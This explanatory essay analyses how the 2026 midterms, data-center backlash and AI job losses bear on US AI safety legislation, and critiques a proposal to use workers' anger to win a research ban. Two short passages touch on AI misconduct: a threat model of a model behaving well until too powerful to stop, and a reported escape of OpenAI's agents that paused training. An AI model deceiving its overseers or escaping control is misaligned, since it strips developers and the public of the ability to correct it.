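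On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a presidential veto would take about 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim expects a strong bill to pass early in 2027 and thinks President Trump might sign it.

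### Which events advanced careful rules

By early December, the executive branch had done more than voters to put frontier AI under supervision. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize the Trump administration's existing approach. The White House had also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A month before the election, it had set up its Super Intelligence Force, the body responsible for this deadline (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). These steps are more likely a response to security fears than to electricity prices, and a later president could drop them.

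The ballot measures restricted construction and did not require anyone to test a model, but the midterm results made a law more likely to pass. Representative Lori Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, claims the results as a mandate for AI guardrails. Voters' wishes are broader than her bill, though. A poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, which could mean fewer data centers, slower adoption at work or limits on research.

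### How anger could weaken careful rules

**Jobs could crowd out other risks.** People notice when they or their friends lose work, they vote on it, and every party already knows how to campaign on jobs. In early 2025, Leicht argued in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that labor issues tend to take over any debate they enter. His main evidence was a White House press conference on Stargate, a $500 billion data center project, where reporters repeatedly asked about jobs. He expected safety arguments to lose headlines and attention in Congress.

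In 2026, AI became a bigger political issue and safety bills became stronger. Attention to AI can evidently grow enough to cover several concerns at once. But this was not a full test, because Congress was not dealing with a jobs crisis. If unemployment reached 8 percent, the committees that would write safety rules might spend their time on unemployment benefits instead.

**Voters could back measures aimed at the wrong target.** A data center is easier to see and vote against than an AI model. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) consider local objections legitimate but worry that they distract from the power of AI companies. Newton points out that companies can build in other states or countries instead. Gradient Flow's *Why data centers became the face of the AI backlash* adds that the new locations may be less accountable.

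Limits on data centers could still slow AI, since training large models takes a lot of computing power. Goldman Sachs estimated that the states likely to restrict construction hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity. If half of that capacity moved elsewhere and the other half was delayed by a year, the delay would affect a little under a quarter of the planned expansion. But a company short of computing power could keep training its next model by serving fewer customers. A delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time to test models or improve safeguards, which a construction ban does not require.

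**Governments could loosen rules to protect growth.** When workers are losing jobs, a government may not want to burden the one booming industry. Governments have this motive even in good times. In December 2025, the Trump administration ordered officials to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that party leaders in Washington feared that blocking data centers would slow the economy and help China.

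However, voters may not reward this. Less than a year after the order, the strongest bills in Congress all left stricter state laws alone. A government would also find it hard to defend AI companies that the public blamed for unemployment. Looser rules seem more likely after a collapse in AI investment, when output, share prices and tax revenue would fall together and politicians would be desperate to revive the industry.

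**Turnover and distrust could weaken agencies and treaties.** A new regulator needs years to hire experts and learn its work. Other countries will hesitate to sign an agreement if they expect the next government to abandon it. Funke and colleagues found that financial crises left governments weaker. Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, warned that a party returning to power with a mandate to undo its opponents' work could repeal orders by reflex and regulate AI companies out of revenge. The incident hotline with China, which Amodei credits to the White House, could be at risk if relations worsened or a new president lost interest.

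But turnover in Congress can also strengthen rules, and in 2026 it probably did. The incoming majority could turn temporary White House measures into a statute, which is harder to reverse. Turnover is more likely to weaken rules if control of Congress keeps changing during a long dip in living standards, because each majority could then rewrite the rules before companies and inspectors had learned to work with them.

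**Violence could bring repression.** In April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Attacks like this can lead governments to treat peaceful critics as a security threat, and can drive moderate supporters away. When the Luddites asked for regulation and broke machines, the government sent soldiers and executed some of them. Reform can accompany repression, as it did after the Swing riots, but almost none of those rioters could vote for Parliament. Most opponents of AI in 2026 used elections and town meetings, so there is little sign yet that violence has weakened or strengthened AI rules.

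### How anger could strengthen careful rules

**Anger could bring more people into the coalition for limits on AI.** Unions could add members that the small AI safety movement lacks. Leicht cites an early attempt by safety groups to win the actors' union SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of large models. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

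By 2026 the politics looked more favorable to AI rules. Hashim reports that election groups funded by the AI industry did badly in the midterms while groups that support safety rules did very well, so members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's money.

Leicht sees a risk in every choice of allies. If safety groups join workers who want to stop AI, they may lose access to officials who favor the technology. If they side with those officials, they may also face a backlash. If they avoid both sides, no politician may care enough to pass their proposals, some of which are expensive. The coalition of 2026 was also loose. Newton notes that it included over 800 local campaigns against data centers, parents whose children were harmed by chatbots, and AI safety groups. He writes that these members had little contact with each other and didn't agree on what "safe" AI would mean. Residents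 who have blocked a data center may have no further interest in how OpenAI tests a model.

**Anger could slow adoption**, which might reduce job losses and give regulators time to learn. Cameron cites an analysis in which Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek contrast runaway job displacement with a scenario where regulation and public skepticism keep the effects on workers manageable. This is a scenario, not a forecast. J.P. Morgan's Stephanie Aliaga noted after the midterms that earlier efforts to slow construction had either been temporary or struggled to advance.

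Slower adoption also doesn't necessarily slow research. If hospitals and banks delay using AI, developers lose revenue that would have paid for new models, but investors who expect the delay to end may keep funding them. Regulators would then have more time to prepare, but more powerful systems would eventually arrive all at once.

### Using job losses to win a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred want campaigners to use workers' anger deliberately. They begin with the premise, taken from the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, that human survival may depend on a long-lasting ban on research into advanced AI. They use "ban" broadly, to include a temporary moratorium that gives safety research time to catch up. Amodei would reject the premise because he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small.

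The next premise is that accidents are an unreliable way to build support for a ban. A dangerous model might give no warning, behaving well until it was too powerful to stop. The escape of OpenAI's agents is partial evidence against the premise. It was far from a catastrophe, but it alarmed Altman and stopped OpenAI's training for a time. Still, it is easier to alarm people who run an AI company than to persuade the public to support a worldwide ban.

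Job losses also have to come quickly for the strategy to work. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that in a slow transition, new jobs appear, governments make small concessions, and workers blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. A sudden shock would give workers in many countries the same problem at the same time. They are therefore wary of policies that soften the losses, and suggest that it might even make sense to support faster automation in the short run. AI's effects on jobs in late 2026 were neither sudden nor easy to detect. Voters turned against data centers anyway, which undermines the idea that people must suffer before they will act, though a local building ban is a much smaller demand than an end to AI research.

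Displaced workers would then have to blame AI and cooperate across borders. Many North Americans in the 2023 survey on responses to AI and offshoring were ready to support limits on immigration instead. An international ban would also need China's agreement, and the only legal union federation there answers to the Communist Party and could hardly force the government to agree.

The weakest premise is that workers would demand an end to research. People lose their jobs when employers use AI, not when a laboratory trains a new model. A union could therefore be satisfied with limits on use, or with money, which West Coast dockworkers took in 1960 in return for accepting machines. Sterri and Skjelbred consider a ban on use dangerous because they expect investors to keep funding research until the ban ends, when companies would suddenly release much more capable systems. They hope a severe enough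 jobs crisis would persuade people to freeze AI altogether. But their main historical example, the Luddites, fought machines that employers were already using.

Even a successful campaign might ban the wrong thing. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that an angry labor movement could stigmatize AI safety research because that research might one day allow more automation. They reply that unions may learn to tell safety research from work on more powerful models. This would be difficult, since some methods serve both purposes. Training a model with human feedback, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful to customers.

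The strategy is also ethically doubtful. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that it is less objectionable than allowing accidents, because societies usually let firms replace workers with machines if they follow fair procedures. But that defense suits a firm that automates to cut costs better than a campaigner who wants workers to suffer so that they will protest. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that mass unemployment could also give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI and could raise the risk of war. The plan might need one group to speed up automation while another organized its victims, and it would probably collapse if the victims found out.

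### Leicht on politics without policy

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht considers the same political opening and is much less confident that anyone can control where it leads. His test for a policy is whether a mainstream politician would be happy to introduce it as a bill tomorrow. In 2025, he thought none of the leading ideas on AI and jobs passed this test.

| Proposal | Leicht's main objection |
|---|---|
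| A basic income for everyone | It provides money but not purpose or bargaining power, and loses support once people expect to pay for others |
| A share of computing power for everyone | Few voters think they need it |
| AI that helps workers instead of replacing them | Developers have stronger reasons to build agents that work alone |
| Legal barriers to using AI | Firms find ways around them, and economies that restrict AI too much fall behind |

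If politicians have no workable plan, Leicht expects them to reuse old ideas, such as tariffs, cutting the ties between AI developers and the largest technology companies, or rules like those that keep machines out of US ports. These would do little for most displaced workers. AI policy would also suffer more widely, because politicians would stop listening to experts who had nothing practical to offer.

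The data center votes fit this warning, since towns used familiar zoning powers against a problem that zoning can barely affect. The safety bills don't fit it, because researchers and companies had been working on tests, audits and incident reports for years, so lawmakers who wanted to act had proposals to choose from. Hall's advice to prepare good policies before a backlash therefore looks sound, and it may be more urgent for jobs than for safety. By 2026, Leicht was discussing hiring subsidies for junior staff and the use of corporate income taxes to pay for the transition.

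Leicht's account of what angry people ask for also fits the evidence better than Sterri and Skjelbred's. When voters had a direct say in 2026, they chose measures that protected their own towns. Sterri and Skjelbred were right that economic grievances can reach people who have never joined a campaign about AI safety. But the safety proposals in Congress came from people who wanted to make AI development safer, few of whom wanted to end it.

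### The Factory Acts

Britain's Factory Acts show that careful rules can emerge from hard times, though slowly. Mechanized cotton mills began to spread in the 1770s. In 1819 Parliament limited children's working hours in the mills, but many owners ignored the law. Enforcement was left to local magistrates, some of whom had ties to mill owners. In the early 1830s, workers in the northern textile towns organized a campaign for a ten-hour day, with help from Tory politicians and clergymen.

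The government responded with a commission of inquiry, which many campaigners distrusted. The 1833 law banned most textile mills from employing children under 9, limited those aged 9 to 12 to 48 hours a week, and provided for four government inspectors with the right to enter mills. It did not include the ten-hour day. The campaign had forced the government to act, but the commission proposed the inspectors. Something similar may be happening in Congress, where voters angry about electricity bills have strengthened politicians who want to put evaluators inside AI companies.

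Enforcement was weak at first. Four inspectors and a few assistants had to cover several thousand mills. England had no national register of births until 1837, so parents and employers could easily lie about a child's age, and magistrates often imposed small fines. But the inspectors reported regularly to the government and exposed gaps in the law. In 1844 Parliament required guards on dangerous machinery and limited women's work to twelve hours a day.

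In 1847 Parliament finally limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours of work a day. Mill owners had long warned that shorter hours would ruin them and help foreign competitors. That argument had lost much of its force by the time the law passed, because a slump had left many mills with too few orders to run full days. Many Tory landowners also voted for the law because they resented manufacturers for winning the repeal of the Corn Laws a year earlier. Some owners evaded the limit by staggering shifts, and Parliament had to amend the law in the 1850s.

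This history is evidence that hardship does not always lead governments to loosen rules. The inspectorate began in the same decade as the Chartist movement, survived the severe depression of the early 1840s and became permanent. The delay should be shorter today because people who are angry about AI can vote, while most of the workers who campaigned for the inspectorate could not.

Britain took about sixty years to get from the first cotton mills to the first factory inspectors. Legislators could correct a weak factory law after seeing its results, because a bad mill harmed its own workers rather than the whole country. Inspectors could also see a child at a machine, whereas a dangerous ability in an AI model may not appear in any test. If the most serious risks from AI are real, regulators may not have decades to learn from their mistakes.

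The Factory Acts also did almost nothing for the handloom weavers. They made the new mills safer and shortened the hours, but didn't restore the old trade or compensate the people who had lost it. Similarly, even if Congress passed the strictest of the 2026 AI safety bills, an accountant who had lost her job to a well-tested model would have as much reason to be angry as before.
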